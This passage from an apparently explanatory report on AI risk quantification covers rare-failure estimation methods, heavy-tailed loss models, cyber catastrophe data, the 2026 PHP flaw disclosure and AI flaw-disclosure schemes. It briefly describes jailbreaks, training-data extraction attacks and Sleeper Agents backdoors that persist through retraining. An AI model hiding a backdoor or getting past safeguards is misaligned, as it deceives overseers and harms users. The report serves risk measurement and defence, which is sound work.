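Which method is best depends partly on how one scores the errors. With ordinary squared error, mistaking a one-in-a-billion event for a one-in-a-million event would cost almost nothing, although the estimate is wrong by a factor of a thousand. Wu and Hilton used a score that depends only on the ratio r of the true probability to the estimate:

loss = r − log r − 1

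An estimate ten times too high gives a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low gives a loss of 6.7. The loss is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. But an estimate of zero makes the loss infinite, and importance samplers return zero when they find no failing input. Wu and Hilton dealt with this by first adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer facing a real unknown failure would not have.

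Parulekar and Liu's alternative keeps the loss finite. For a true probability P and an estimate E, it is

loss = ∫ (t − P) / (t + ε)^α dt, from t = P to t = E

where ε is a tiny number that stops the loss from becoming infinite at E = 0. They then weight the losses so that being wrong by a given factor costs about the same however rare the event is. The setting α controls how much worse it is to underestimate. At 1.5, errors in the two directions cost about the same, and at 2, with ε set to zero, the formula becomes the one that Wu and Hilton used.

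The ranking of the methods changes with α. At α = 1.5, splitting came first on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with the recombining method on the two-layer model. At α = 2, the recombining method beat splitting, because it tends to overestimate and the score penalizes underestimates more heavily. A safety team might well prefer estimates that err on the high side, but the recombining method may not produce them on another model, because its overestimates come from a false assumption of independence.

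The measured probabilities used as true answers are also uncertain for the rarest events. If an event has a probability of one in a billion, 4.3 billion random inputs contain only about four cases, so the measured probability has a relative error of 48%.

### Rare responses to a single prompt

Three methods from 2026 estimate the elicitation probability of one prompt at a time. A developer could use them to estimate this probability for the worst test queries, and then extrapolate from the results as Jones and colleagues do.

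**Weighted ensembles** apply splitting to half-written responses. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts many responses at once and pauses them periodically. At each pause, it sorts the responses into groups by how likely they seem to turn bad, and gives each group about the same number of copies. Suppose there are 1,000 responses, each with a weight of 0.001, and only ten look worrying, so those ten have a total weight of 0.01. After copying, 500 responses share that 0.01 and the other 500 share the remaining 0.99. The model then continues all of them with its normal probabilities, and the final estimate is the total weight of the responses that end badly.

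The estimate is right on average however the tester sorts the responses, but sorting them badly makes it vary widely between runs. The October paper tested this on a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, which wrote a toxic continuation of one prompt about 1.24 times in 100,000. Each run used 14,336 samples. When the researchers sorted responses at random, 91% of runs found no toxic story, and the method was about five times less efficient than plain sampling. Sorting by a toxicity score alone was also worse than plain sampling, because the opening words of a story are a poor guide to how it ends. The best version sorted by the model's internal activity early on and by toxicity later.

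Over 40 runs, the best versions had averages within about 4% of the reference value, but the reference value could easily be off by a quarter. It comes from about a million plain samples, which would have contained only 13 toxic stories. Individual runs also varied by more than the size of the estimate, and the gain over plain sampling was only about twofold.

The method also worked on modern models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. With 1,024 samples on Llama-3.1-8B, it put the probability of a harmful answer to a disinformation prompt at 2.2%, compared with 2.6% from 10,000 plain samples. Such methods are needed for failures far rarer than these.

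**Amplify, Locate, Estimate** is for failures that fine-tuning has made rare. Reichherzer and colleagues compare the original model's probability for each possible next token with the fine-tuned model's, and then push the probabilities in the opposite direction:

log p_α = log p_original + α × (log p_original − log p_fine-tuned) − a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1

Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model, and setting it to 0 gives the original. Values above 0 give models that nobody trained, in which the suppressed failure becomes common. The researchers choose an α at which failures are frequent but the logarithm of the failure rate still seems to rise linearly with α. They can choose it without checking any outputs for failures, by measuring how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the original's.

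Then they check 1,024 outputs at that one value. The fraction that fail gives the failure rate there. The slope of the line is the average rate at which the log-probabilities of those failures change with α. In the example of the leaked secret, 124 of 1,024 outputs failed at α = 4.5, or 12%. The fine-tuned model is 5.5 steps away. If the slope were 1.6 per step, its failure rate would be 0.12 × e^(−1.6 × 5.5), or about 2 in 100,000. A slope of 1.8 would cut that estimate to a third, so a small error in the slope causes a large error in the estimate.

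The team compared 41 estimates with direct counts, and 37 were within a factor of three. The rarest failures had rates of a few in 100,000. All the tests used Qwen3-8B and fairly short pieces of code. The method also needs the token probabilities of both models, which outsiders can get only for open-weight models.

The same 1,024 outputs can also give an importance-sampling estimate, which was more accurate when a failure could take only one form. In longer code, the pushed model sometimes failed in different ways from the fine-tuned model, and reweighting its failures could then give a very inaccurate estimate. One such estimate was about 75 times too low, while the straight line's was 31% too high. The line's worst estimates were about eight times too low and five times too high.

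**Path sampling** comes from statistical physics, where researchers use it to study rare changes in molecules. In February, Dorman and colleagues applied it to the hard-to-read text that an 8-million-parameter story model occasionally writes. Their program cuts a finished story at a random point, has the model rewrite the rest, and keeps or rejects the new version by a rule that favours hard-to-read text. It repeats this several million times, strengthening the preference in stages, then combines all the samples and corrects for the preference.

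Using about 400 million generated tokens, the program measured text orders of magnitude rarer than plain sampling could measure with the same number of tokens. The most extreme estimates were still changing noticeably as the program ran, so they are probably accurate only to the nearest power of ten. Many of the hardest texts sampled repeated one syllable dozens of times, which suggests that a simple filter for repetition could catch them before a user sees them.

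### When the tests don't match real use

The rule of three and the forecasting method both assume that test queries are a random sample of real ones. If they aren't, the rule of three can still give a bound, provided no query is more than k times as common in real use as in the tests. Each failing query then adds at most k times as much to the failure rate in real use as in the tests, so the bound rises from 3/n to 3k/n. With a million clean tests and k = 20, that allows up to 60,000 failures in a billion uses. If the tests left out some kind of query entirely, the rule gives no bound.

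Jones and colleagues did not test their forecasts on a changed mix of queries. They suggest repeating the fit on live traffic, which would help with gradual changes. Importance sampling works better for a known change, because the tester can recalculate the weights, as long as the special source covers the new failing inputs. But it requires an exact probability for every input, and nobody can specify these for what the public will type. The single-prompt methods don't need these probabilities, because their estimates cover only one prompt.

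### When the judge is wrong

A person or an automated system has to judge which outputs are failures. If the judge misses half of them, the rule-of-three bound doubles. False alarms distort the estimate more when failures are rare. A judge that wrongly flags one good response in 10,000 will flag about 100 in a million, so if the true failure rate is one in a million, about 99% of the flagged responses will be good. Methods that steer towards high scores can make this worse, because they will also steer towards responses that the judge wrongly scores as failures.

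Wu and Hilton avoided the problem by using a single token as the failure, and Reichherzer and colleagues by using code that a program could check. Few dangers are that easy to define. For the others, plain samples and weighted ensembles work best, because the tester can keep the outputs and judge them again if the definition changes. Liu and colleagues tested this by lowering the toxicity score that counted as a failure, which made failures more than six times as common. Re-scored samples from weighted ensembles sorted by internal activity gave estimates within about 2% of the reference value. Two other methods, which had learned to steer towards the original kind of failure, gave estimates about 60% too low.

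### When the failure gives no warning

Suppose a flaw has a hidden trigger, as a backdoor does, and inputs close to the trigger look entirely normal. The ten worst test queries contain no hint of the flaw, so the forecasting line misses it. Importance sampling finds no failing input and gives an estimate of zero. Splitting cannot progress because there are no intermediate levels between normal behavior and failure. Dorman and colleagues similarly note that, for rare properties that are either present or absent, path sampling needs a substitute score that rises gradually.

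The rule of three still holds, at least for random use. A million tests without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that ordinary users will hit the trigger no more than about three times in a million uses. This limit does not apply to someone who already knows the trigger.

Methods that need no failing input might in principle give better estimates. Wu and Hilton give the example of a program that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code 256 bits long. Finding an input that produces a particular code is computationally infeasible, but we can still estimate that code's probability as 1 in 2^256 by treating the output as random. This works because people understand how hashes behave, and no one understands a large language model that well. The recombining method also assumes an independence that a planted trigger could easily violate.

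### When the attacker learns from each attempt

The forecasts by Jones and colleagues cover attackers who write all their queries in advance. Real attackers read a refusal and try something else, as the US government auditors did when they got past the safeguards of four chatbots. Their next query is no longer a random draw from the same source, so neither the forecasting line nor a count of queries that caused no failure applies to these attackers.

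Part of the method may still help defenders with their own searches. In another experiment, Jones and colleagues had to choose between a cheap model that could write many attacks and a better one that could write fewer for the same cost. Using their forecasts, they picked the right model in 63% of 223 settings, and in 79% of those where the choice made more than a hundredfold difference. Always picking the model that was the right choice more often would have been correct 54% of the time.

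The rule of three can also cover attackers who adapt, if the tester counts whole attacks instead of queries. Suppose 30 skilled people each spend a week trying to break a system, working separately, and all of them fail. The 95% upper bound on the success rate of similar attacks is then 3/30, or about 10%. The hundreds of thousands of queries they sent don't lower that bound, and the bound doesn't cover attackers with more time or better tools.

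## How large could the worst losses be?

Even a developer who knew exactly how often a system fails would not know how large a loss its worst failure could cause. Few large losses from AI are on record, so analysts estimate the worst case by extrapolating from smaller losses, using evidence from other technologies or relying on expert judgement.

The frequency of losses is usually easier to measure than their size. Peters and Eian (2026), in *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events*, used 12 weeks of security data from about 111,000 computers at 23 organisations to predict which computers would have a security incident the following week. Given one computer that went on to have an incident and one that didn't, their model would rank the first as riskier about 90% of the time. The model was trained on more than a thousand incidents. It didn't cover the size of losses,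 and there is no comparable number of catastrophes from which to estimate how large the worst losses could be.

### Power laws

The simplest model of a heavy tail is a power law. If the tail starts at losses of size x_min, the chance that a loss in the tail is larger than x is

S(x) = (x / x_min)^(−α)

The exponent α determines how quickly large losses become rare. Each tenfold increase in size divides the chance of a loss at least that large by 10^α, which is about 6 if α is 0.8, 10 if α is 1 and 16 if α is 1.2.

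Whether the average loss is finite depends on α. Losses can be divided into bands of $1 million to $10 million, $10 million to $100 million, and so on without limit. If α is 1, the losses in each band are ten times as large as those in the band before and a tenth as common, so every band adds the same amount to the average, which is therefore infinite. If α is below 1, each band adds more than the one before, and the average is again infinite. If α is above 1, each band adds less than the one before, and the average is finite. It equals x_min × α / (α − 1), which is six times x_min when α = 1.2.

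The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, depends on the squares of the losses. The squares grow a hundredfold from one band to the next, so the variance is infinite unless α is above 2.

Real losses have an upper limit, because there is only so much to lose. When a model gives an infinite average loss, the actual average depends in practice on that limit, and collecting more data doesn't make the average of past losses a reliable guide. If the tail exponent α is 0.8, for example, the total of all losses in a long record is typically only about five times the largest one, however long the record gets.

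Even when the average loss is finite, it can be hard to estimate from past losses. If α is 1.2, a quarter of the expected loss comes from losses more than 1,000 times x_min, but only about one loss in 4,000 is that large. There is a 90% chance that a record of 400 losses contains none of them.

The return period is the average time between events of at least a given size. With r events a year above x_min, it is

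T = (x / x_min)^α / r

Suppose ten losses a year exceed $1 million. The table shows how often much larger losses would occur, and how the average loss depends on the largest loss a single event can cause.

| α | Return period, $1 billion | Return period, $100 billion | Average loss if losses stop at $1 billion | Average loss if losses stop at $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 25 years | 1,000 years | $16 million | $75 million |
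| 1.0 | 100 years | 10,000 years | $8 million | $15 million |
| 1.2 | 400 years | 100,000 years | $4.7 million | $5.7 million |

A return period of 25 years means a 33% chance of at least one billion-dollar loss in the next ten years, while one of 400 years means a 2.5% chance.

It takes a lot of data to tell whether α is 0.8 or 1.2. With n losses above x_min, the standard error of the estimated α is about α/√n. If the true value is 1, then 100 losses, or ten years of data in this example, will usually give an estimate between 0.8 and 1.2. Narrowing that range to between 0.95 and 1.05 would take about 1,500 losses, or 150 years of data.

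### Losses above a threshold

Small losses rarely follow a power law, so analysts often set a high threshold, u, and model only the losses above it. The usual formula is the generalised Pareto distribution, which Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, applies to AI. The chance that a loss above u is also above some larger amount y is

(1 + ξ(y − u)/β)^(−1/ξ)

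Here β sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy, and for very large losses the formula behaves like a power law with α = 1/ξ. The average is therefore infinite if ξ is 1 or more. As ξ approaches zero, the formula approaches an exponential curve, which falls much faster. If ξ is negative, there is a largest possible loss.

Suppose the threshold u and the scale parameter β are both $10 million. If the shape parameter ξ is 1, one in 100 of the losses above the threshold exceeds $1 billion. If ξ is 0.5, about one in 2,500 does. If ξ is 0, the proportion is effectively zero.

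Extreme value theory, which is also used to forecast a model's worst responses, justifies this formula. For a wide range of distributions, losses above a high enough threshold approximately follow it. But the theory doesn't specify how high the threshold must be. If the analyst sets it too low, ordinary losses distort the estimate of the tail, but setting it too high leaves too few losses for a reliable estimate.

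### Data breaches and NotPetya

Researchers have disagreed for years about the tail of cyber losses. In *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber Risks* (2010), Thomas Maillart and Didier Sornette reported that the number of personal records lost in a data breach followed a power law with α of about 0.7. In *Hype and Heavy Tails* (2016), Benjamin Edwards, Steven Hofmeyr and Stephanie Forrest found that breach sizes were lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. They also found that breaches had become neither larger nor more frequent over the previous decade, since a lognormal distribution produces an occasional enormous breach even when there is no upward trend.

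A lognormal distribution has a finite average and variance, but it can look just like a power law over the range where there are data. Suppose 10% of losses exceed $10 million and 1% exceed $100 million under both distributions. The chance of a loss above $1 billion is then one in 1,000 under the power law and one in 2,700 under the lognormal, so an analyst would need thousands of losses to tell them apart. For a loss above $100 billion, the chance is one in 100,000 under the power law and one in 42 million under the lognormal.

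In 2017 a single cyberattack, NotPetya, caused greater losses than years of ordinary attacks. Russian military hackers hid the destructive program in updates to Ukrainian accounting software. It spread far beyond Ukraine within hours and wiped computers at companies including the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. A White House assessment put the damage at about $10 billion. Any estimate of the average cost of a malware outbreak made just before the attack would have had to be redone.

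### Extrapolating from smaller events

A recent catalogue lists only 24 cyber catastrophes in 30 years, which is too few to fit a curve to. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) tries to get around this by studying smaller events of the same kind. These "kittens" hit at least two organisations and cost less than $1 billion in total.

The team used a language model to sort cyber insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 into one-off losses and losses with a shared cause. The shared-cause losses came from more than 150 events and accounted for over 5,000 claims. A manual check of 600 claims found four mistakes. Four events from the catalogue of catastrophes also appeared in the claims, including the CrowdStrike outage. The largest was the MOVEit theft of 2023, in which criminals used a previously unknown flaw in a file-transfer program to steal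 data from the organisations that ran it.

Insurance claims don't reveal the full cost of an event, because insurers pay nothing below a deductible or above a limit. Henderson and colleagues therefore measured an event's size by the number of organisations that made a claim, with an adjustment for years in which they had fewer claims. The best-fitting power law had an α of 0.74, so an event ten times larger is 5.5 times rarer. (The paper gives the exponent as 1.74 because it uses the probability density, whose exponent is always one higher.)

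Taken literally, an α of 0.74 means that the average event has infinitely many victims, which is impossible. Dollar losses may also have a thinner tail than victim counts. Henderson and colleagues cite research on data breaches in which the cost per record fell as breaches grew. If an event's total cost rose as the number of victims to the power 0.7, α for dollars would be 0.74 / 0.7, or about 1.06, and the average cost would be finite.

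The team then drew 10,000 random samples from the recorded events, with repeats allowed, and fitted a new power law to each. This method, called bootstrapping, shows how much the answer depends on which events happened to occur.

| Size of event | Average return period | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Same as MOVEit | 4.2 years | 2.9 years |
| 10 times MOVEit | 28 years | 40 years |
| 100 times MOVEit | 206 years | 621 years |
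| 250 times MOVEit | 474 years | 1,904 years |

For an event 100 times the size of MOVEit, the return periods from the fitted curves have a standard deviation three times their average. Averaging return periods makes disasters look rarer than the curves imply. If half the curves had a return period of 25 years and half had 400, the average would be about 210 years, but the average yearly chance would be 2.1%, or one event every 47 years.

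The power law passed a standard test of whether it could plausibly have produced the data. A lognormal distribution and a power law with a cutoff, which makes the very largest events rarer than a pure power law does, both fitted slightly better, but not by enough to choose between the three. There is some reason to expect a cutoff, since during NotPetya, companies that had heard the news switched off their computers before the program could reach them. Henderson and colleagues extrapolated from the pure power law because they wanted a worst case.

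Even so, the worst case may be too mild. An event ten times the size of MOVEit should occur about once in 28 years, according to the study. If MOVEit cost $1 billion, nine events of at least $10 billion occurred between 1998 and 2026. If such events occurred at random, once in 28 years on average, the chance of seeing nine or more in that period would be about one in a million.

Henderson and colleagues reply that 82% of the losses in the catalogue date from 1998 to 2004, when computer worms were at their most destructive. Only one event since 2005 was ten times larger than CrowdStrike, which the catalogue puts at $1.7 billion. This is a reasonable defence of the estimate for recent years. It also means the curve describes one period, which AI could end just as better security ended the previous one.

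The study values an event with as many victims as MOVEit at $2 billion, so an event with 100 times as many victims, expected about once in 206 years, would cost $200 billion. Natural disasters have caused losses of that size twice in the past 20 years, and Henderson and colleagues conclude that insurers could cope. But the cost of even a well-documented event is uncertain. The catalogue's $1.7 billion estimate for the CrowdStrike outage is less than a third of the $5.4 billion that Parametrix estimated for the largest US companies alone.

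### Borrowing a distribution

Nobody has 150 comparable AI events, let alone a bootstrap of them. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, suggests starting with the losses of a similar technology that has a longer history, and adding a small chance of something much worse:

S_AI(x) = (1 − ε) × S_known(x) + ε × S_heavy(x)

The first part is the borrowed distribution. The second is a heavy-tailed distribution, such as a generalised Pareto, and ε is the chance that a given failure comes from it. Experts first choose ε and the shape of the tail, and analysts revise both as data on the AI system come in.

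The small second part can dominate the result. Suppose that a conventional payment system's failures cost $2 million on average, and that an AI system's failures cost the same except for 1% whose costs follow a power law starting at $10 million. With an α of 1.5, the AI system's average failure costs about $2.3 million. With an α of 1.1 it costs about $3.1 million, and with an α of 1 or less the average is infinite. Estimating α from data will be slow, because only about 100 of every 10,000 failures would come from the tail.

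Perrier tried the method on an imaginary business that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. In one version of the model, replacing all three stages with AI reduced the average loss from 13.0 to 11.8 units. The loss that the business would stay below 95% of the time fell from 42.8 to 30.6. But the average of the worst 5% of losses rose from 50.5 to 63.1. A manager who looked only at the first two figures would think the business had become safer in every way.

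In a second version, which treated each stage as either working or failing to some degree, full automation made all three figures worse. The numbers in both versions are made up, and Perrier assumed the heavier tail, so neither version is evidence that AI makes extreme losses more likely. But they show that two reasonable ways of connecting the same three stages can give different answers about whether AI raises the average loss.

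### Building a loss from a scenario

Another approach is to break a disaster into steps and estimate each one. In an invented example, 2,000 companies let the same AI agent handle their payments, and an attacker might find a flaw in it.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker finds a usable flaw this year | 2% | 6% | 18% |
| If so, the attack reaches most customers before anyone notices | 5% | 15% | 45% |
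| If so, the provider fails to stop it in time | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Chance of all three | 0.02% | 0.36% | 6.5% |
| Damage | $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
| Expected yearly loss | $200,000 | $36 million | $6.5 billion |

The highest answer is more than 30,000 times the lowest, but the four estimates are unlikely to be all too low or all too high. A Monte Carlo simulation accounts for this by drawing a random value for each estimate, multiplying the values together and repeating this thousands of times. Suppose each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, errors by the same factor are equally likely in either direction, and the errors are independent. Then 90% of the results fall between about $2 million and $630 million a year. The average is about $160 million, more than four times the middle estimate, because a few very large results pull it up.

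The errors in these estimates may not be independent. Someone who underestimates attackers will probably make the first two estimates too low, and perhaps the damage estimate too, so the true range is wider than the simulated range.

In this exercise, about two-thirds of the uncertainty comes from the damage estimate, so that is the estimate to improve first. Knowing the exact chance of the first step would only narrow the range to between $2.6 million and $510 million. Estimating the damage to within a factor of three, instead of ten, would narrow it to between $4.7 million and $270 million.

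*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) builds much larger models of this kind for nine types of cybercrime, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by governments. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attacks each attempts in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage if it does. The chance of success is calculated by multiplying the chances of completing several steps, such as getting into a network and then moving through it.

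Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited estimated how much AI would change each number in the simulation of ransomware attacks on small businesses. Each gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their reasons as a group and revised their answers. The simulation combined the answers by picking one expert at a time and drawing every number from that expert's ranges, which preserved the experts' disagreements in the result.

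The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. One expert gave a figure for attacks with AI that was a third of the figure for attacks without it, apparently because they overlooked the starting value.

A language model playing five imaginary experts supplied the estimates for the other eight types of crime. For ransomware, where the team could compare the model's estimates with human ones, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. The human estimates of how much AI increased the total harm were sometimes more than ten times the model's.

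In seven of the nine models, AI as it stood in October 2025 increased the expected harm. In the other two, AI seemed to reduce expected harm, but this was partly a statistical artifact. The language model gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the ones it had started from, and cutting off the high end of a range lowers its average even if the most likely value stays the same.

The tail is the weakest part of these models. For quantities such as damage, the team used a distribution with a fixed maximum, whose average is

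(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If an expert puts the lowest damage at $1 million, the most likely at $5 million and the highest at $100 million, the average is about $20 million. If the expert raises the highest to $1 billion, the average rises to $170 million. The average therefore depends mostly on the expert's estimate of the worst case, which is the number they know least about. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that damage per attack is probably heavy-tailed and suggest estimating the tail separately. They add that decision-makers might find the chance of exceeding a certain loss more useful than an average.

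### Imagined disasters

A scenario model covers only disasters that somebody has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a way to think of more. One group writes detailed accounts of disasters that have never happened. A separate group of underwriters, who price risks for insurers, estimates how likely each disaster is and how much it would cost. The organisers combine these estimates with estimates from real events, publish the results and start again with a new story.

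The US government already does something similar for terrorism insurance. In one exercise, it described a car bomb scattering radioactive material in Atlanta, specifying the street corner, the morning and the wind direction. It asked insurers to estimate their losses from property damage, business interruption and claims by workers. Carpenter and colleagues want underwriters to estimate the probability of such scenarios as well.

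Their model estimates how much expected loss an analyst misses by looking only at history. Suppose a disaster happens about once every 200 years and costs $20 billion on average, which works out to $100 million a year. If the analyst has a 30% chance of taking it into account anyway, their estimate will be too low by $70 million a year on average.

Vivid stories can also make people overestimate a risk, so Carpenter and colleagues keep the writers and underwriters apart. Sceptical underwriters can give a frightening story a tiny probability. If the underwriters are as anxious as the writers, the routine may produce a false alarm, especially in its early rounds, when there are few other estimates to balance a bad one.

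A bomb on that exact corner on that exact morning had almost no chance of happening, so underwriters who took the story literally would put its probability near zero. They have to estimate the chance of any attack of that kind, and somebody has to decide which attacks count as the same kind. If two stories overlap, adding their losses counts some of the risk twice.

Underwriters also get no feedback on events that never happen, so they may not improve with practice. The model assumes the average loss is finite, which excludes power laws with an α of 1 or less. The paper works out the mathematics of the routine but does not report a trial of it. The routine's most useful product might be the stories, because a detailed account of how a disaster unfolds also shows where someone could have stopped it.

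### The $100 billion scenario

In their report on insuring AI agents, Trout and colleagues describe a disaster that causes about $100 billion in direct damage and then costs the US economy several trillion dollars over five years. They give no probability for it. The direct damage would be 50 times the $2 billion that Henderson and colleagues assign to MOVEit. By their averages, a cyber event of that size would have a return period of between 28 and 206 years.

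Most of the loss in this scenario comes from how people react. Insurers suddenly stop covering AI, companies stop adopting it because they can't get insurance, regulators tighten restrictions and investors withdraw their money. According to the report, if the disaster were an accident, it could set adoption back by a decade, as nuclear accidents did for nuclear power.

The report's main precedent is the attacks of 11 September 2001. Insurers then excluded terrorism from their policies, which halted large construction projects and grounded airlines until the government stepped in. The report puts the loss of life and property at $56 billion and the total cost, including lost economic output, at about $150 billion, both in 2026 dollars.

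Those figures support a much smaller multiplier than the scenario uses. The total cost of the attacks was 2.7 times the direct loss. With that multiplier, $100 billion in direct damage would mean a total cost of about $270 billion. A total of $3 trillion would require a multiplier of 30.

The ratio could be higher for AI because so much of the economy now depends on it. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that AI investment contributed more than one percentage point of US growth in 2025, and that AI companies account for about three-quarters of the stock market's returns since ChatGPT appeared. A sudden loss of confidence could therefore do far more damage than the failure that set it off. But investors might also lose confidence for other reasons, such as disappointing profits, so it would be misleading to blame a crash entirely on the failure that came just before it. Trout and colleagues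 concede that the exact mechanism is hard to predict. The figure of several trillion dollars is best read as the possible loss if all the reactions occurred together.

### Are such numbers worth having?

One view is that estimates this uncertain should not guide decisions at all. A plausible change in α turns a 400-year event into a 25-year one. Even for ransomware, a familiar crime, the human experts and the language model sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. Every method also depends on a guess about the unobserved part of the tail. A precise-looking figure may make people more confident, and anyone with an interest in the answer can choose assumptions that produce the one they want.

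Murray and colleagues accept much of this, and advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers for now. They argue that publishing the numbers still helps experts find out exactly where they disagree. Two people who both call a risk "high" may mean different things. If one thinks a provider would stop an attack 80% of the time and the other thinks 20%, they know what to argue about, and perhaps what to test. A company that connects an agent to its payment system has decided that the risk is acceptable, so it is relying on a guess about that risk even if it hasn't written down a number.

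Some conclusions also hold across the whole range. In the payment example, a safeguard that halves the chance of any one step halves the expected loss, whatever the other estimates are. It is therefore a better purchase than an equally priced safeguard that cuts the chance of a step by a tenth.

Deciding whether to buy the safeguard at all is harder. Suppose it costs $20 million a year and halves the expected annual loss. If that loss is $160 million, the safeguard saves $80 million and is clearly worthwhile. If the loss is $2 million, it saves $1 million, far less than it costs. Insurers deciding how much capital to hold and regulators setting limits on expected harm face the same difficulty. They need to know the size of the loss itself, and none of these methods can yet reliably estimate that to within a factor of ten for AI disasters.

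## How can flaws be found and repaired before attackers use them?

Repairing a flaw before an attacker finds it reduces the risk, even if nobody can say by how much. The usual method is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately and they publish the details once the maker has made a fix available. Many finders set a deadline, often 90 days, and publish when it expires whether or not the maker has acted. An attacker who finds the same flaw before the maker repairs it can still use it.

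### How long each step took for PHP

In October 2026, developers released fixes for two flaws in PHP, which runs more than 70% of websites by some estimates. Under the right conditions, either flaw let a stranger run commands on a web server. Both flaws were more than a decade old, according to *Human complacency creates the AI age's biggest problems* (Albergotti, 2026).

| Step | What happened | Time taken |
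|---|---|---|
| Search | Nobody noticed the bugs until 2024, when a developer saw signs of one | More than ten years |
| Discovery | Developers suspected a problem but knew of no way to exploit it | About two years |
| Private report | A security company, Calif, reported a working attack on 11 August 2026, and a fix became the top priority | Same day |
| Repair | Developers wrote, tested and packaged the fix | 71 days |
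| Publication | Details leaked, so PHP released the fix on 21 October | A day early |
| Installation | Website owners had to update their own servers | Perhaps half never will |

The two-year delay was the most avoidable. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that the developer noticed the problem while fixing another one that outside auditors had found. Every possible fix had a drawback, such as breaking older websites or forcing changes to many add-ons. The security team decided by consensus and could not agree, so work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation calls this "a structural failure", and the team is now moving towards majority decisions.

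Calif found its attack 12 days after starting an audit, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day. RAND's 2017 study had found such overlap to be rare. But according to *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026), Calif was working in Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to restricted cybersecurity models. Teams that use similar models on the same code will probably find many of the same flaws, as will an attacker with a comparable model.

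The flaws stayed secret until two days before the planned release, when their identification numbers began circulating online. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that Calif had also mistakenly published a video of its attack working. The foundation accuses Chainguard, a software distributor, of then releasing the repaired version early, which let attackers study the fix before most users could install it. Chainguard did not answer Greig's questions. Hundreds of websites went offline on the day of the release, and the internet company Cloudflare saw attempted attacks.

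PHP's developers no longer fix versions older than 8.2, and a scan found at least 758,000 internet addresses running versions too old to receive updates. Researchers at Cisco estimated that about half of all vulnerable systems might never be patched.

The October fix was also incomplete. PHP finished it on 19 November, in an update that repaired seven critical remote code execution (RCE) flaws, which let attackers run commands on someone else's computer (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Another flaw had become public two days after the October release and stayed unrepaired for 27 days (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*).

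### Why a model is harder to repair

PHP's developers could find the faulty code and change it, but a flaw in a language model's learned behaviour may not be located in any particular part of the weights. Even confirming a reported flaw can be difficult. If a prompt produces a forbidden answer 1% of the time, a developer who tries it 100 times has a 37% chance of never seeing that answer.

Developers often respond to a flaw by blocking the prompt that triggers it or training the model to refuse that prompt, which may stop only one form of the flaw. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, found that an odd, repetitive request made ChatGPT print text it had memorised during training, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August 2023 and published 90 days later. Blocking that request would leave the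 memorised text in the model, and a different request might still extract it.

More thorough retraining has failed too. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways to protect Go programs like KataGo, including repeated rounds of training against new attacks. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

Retraining can even make a flaw harder to find. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) gave models a backdoor and then trained them on inputs designed to provoke the bad behaviour. The models could learn to recognise the true trigger more precisely, so they behaved well on similar inputs while the backdoor still worked. A developer can check whether a repair is superficial by leaving some versions of an attack out of the retraining and testing the model on them afterwards, but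 this only works for versions that somebody has thought of.

It is also unclear whom to tell about a flaw. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) developed attacks on open-weight models and tried them on other companies' products. The attacks usually worked on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 but only about 2% of the time on Anthropic's Claude 2. A researcher who reports such a flaw only to the company where they found it may leave others exposed, but telling every company makes a leak more likely.

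### Outside testers

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for disclosing flaws in AI. Researchers would report flaws on a standard form and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would accept reports on a wide range of flaws, offer rewards, and promise not to sue or ban researchers who kept to the rules. A central body would pass each report to every company whose systems might share the flaw.

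Researchers need that promise because the terms of many AI products forbid attempts to get around their safeguards. The US Department of Justice has said since 2022 that it will not prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law. But a company can still close a researcher's account or sue. It's also unclear whether the policy covers someone who tests a chatbot for dangerous advice instead of a security hole.

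Companies have adopted rewards more readily than the rest of the proposal:

- In May 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past a model's safeguards on many different questions.
- In July 2025 OpenAI offered the same amount for one that worked on all ten of its test questions about biology and chemistry. Participants had to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement.
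- In October 2025 Google offered up to $30,000 for security flaws in its AI products, but excluded jailbreaks.
- In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs reward schemes for other companies, published a standard promise of legal protection for AI testing that its clients can adopt.

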